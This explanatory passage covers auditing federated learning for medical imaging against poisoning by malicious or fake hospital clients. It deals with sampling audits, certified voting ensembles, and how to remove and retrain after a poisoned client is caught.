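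There is no register of licences for phones, and Cao and colleagues point out that one powerful computer can simulate many of them. If each phone had to sign its registration with a key built into its chip, an attacker would have to buy or hijack real phones. That would make an attack more expensive but still possible.

### Can an auditor know how many clients are malicious?

The auditor cannot learn this number from the models or the proofs, but can estimate it by visiting a random sample of hospitals. If eight of the 100 are false and the auditor visits 20, the chance of missing all eight is about 16%. With 31 visits the chance is below 5%, so an auditor who finds no false hospital can reject, at the 5% level, the possibility that there are eight or more.

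Visiting a genuine hospital is not enough to find poisoned data. A radiologist could check the labels on a random sample of its registered scans. If the hospital had relabelled 300 of its 1,000 scans, a sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it had relabelled only 20, the sample would include at least one about a third of the time.

Auditors can also report how many malicious hospitals an attack would need, instead of estimating how many there are. Users can then judge whether eight hospitals would plausibly conspire.

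### Removing a client after it is caught

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards efficient and certified recovery from poisoning attacks in federated learning* that identifying malicious clients requires enough model updates. By then, those updates may already be part of the model.

Recovery is simple when separate groups of hospitals train the classifiers that vote. Each hospital affects only its own group's classifier, so the company can delete a malicious hospital's classifier and keep the other 24. If the deleted classifier voted "tumour", the count becomes 18 to 4 and the certified level is still 7, so the label is now safe against seven other malicious hospitals. In general, deleting the classifier lowers the level by at most one and removes at least one malicious hospital from the vote. If the company wants to keep 25 classifiers, it can retrain the affected group without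 the malicious hospital, which takes about a twenty-fifth of the original computation.

Clients' proofs of training help with voting because a failed proof identifies a hospital to remove. Removing an honest hospital's group by mistake reduces accuracy somewhat and can lower the certified level by one.

With a single shared model, the company can't take this shortcut and has to retrain from an earlier checkpoint, unless it trained with differential privacy. In that case, it could keep the model and count the caught hospital toward the number of malicious hospitals a prediction can tolerate. A prediction that tolerates two would then tolerate only one that nobody has found yet. Retraining would restore the full limit but add to the privacy loss.

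The auditor also needs evidence of the recovery. If the system uses voting, the company can publish the removed hospital's ID and show that the fingerprints of the other 24 models have not changed. If the model was retrained, the company has to produce new proofs for every round after the checkpoint. In both cases, the hospital must not be able to return under another name.
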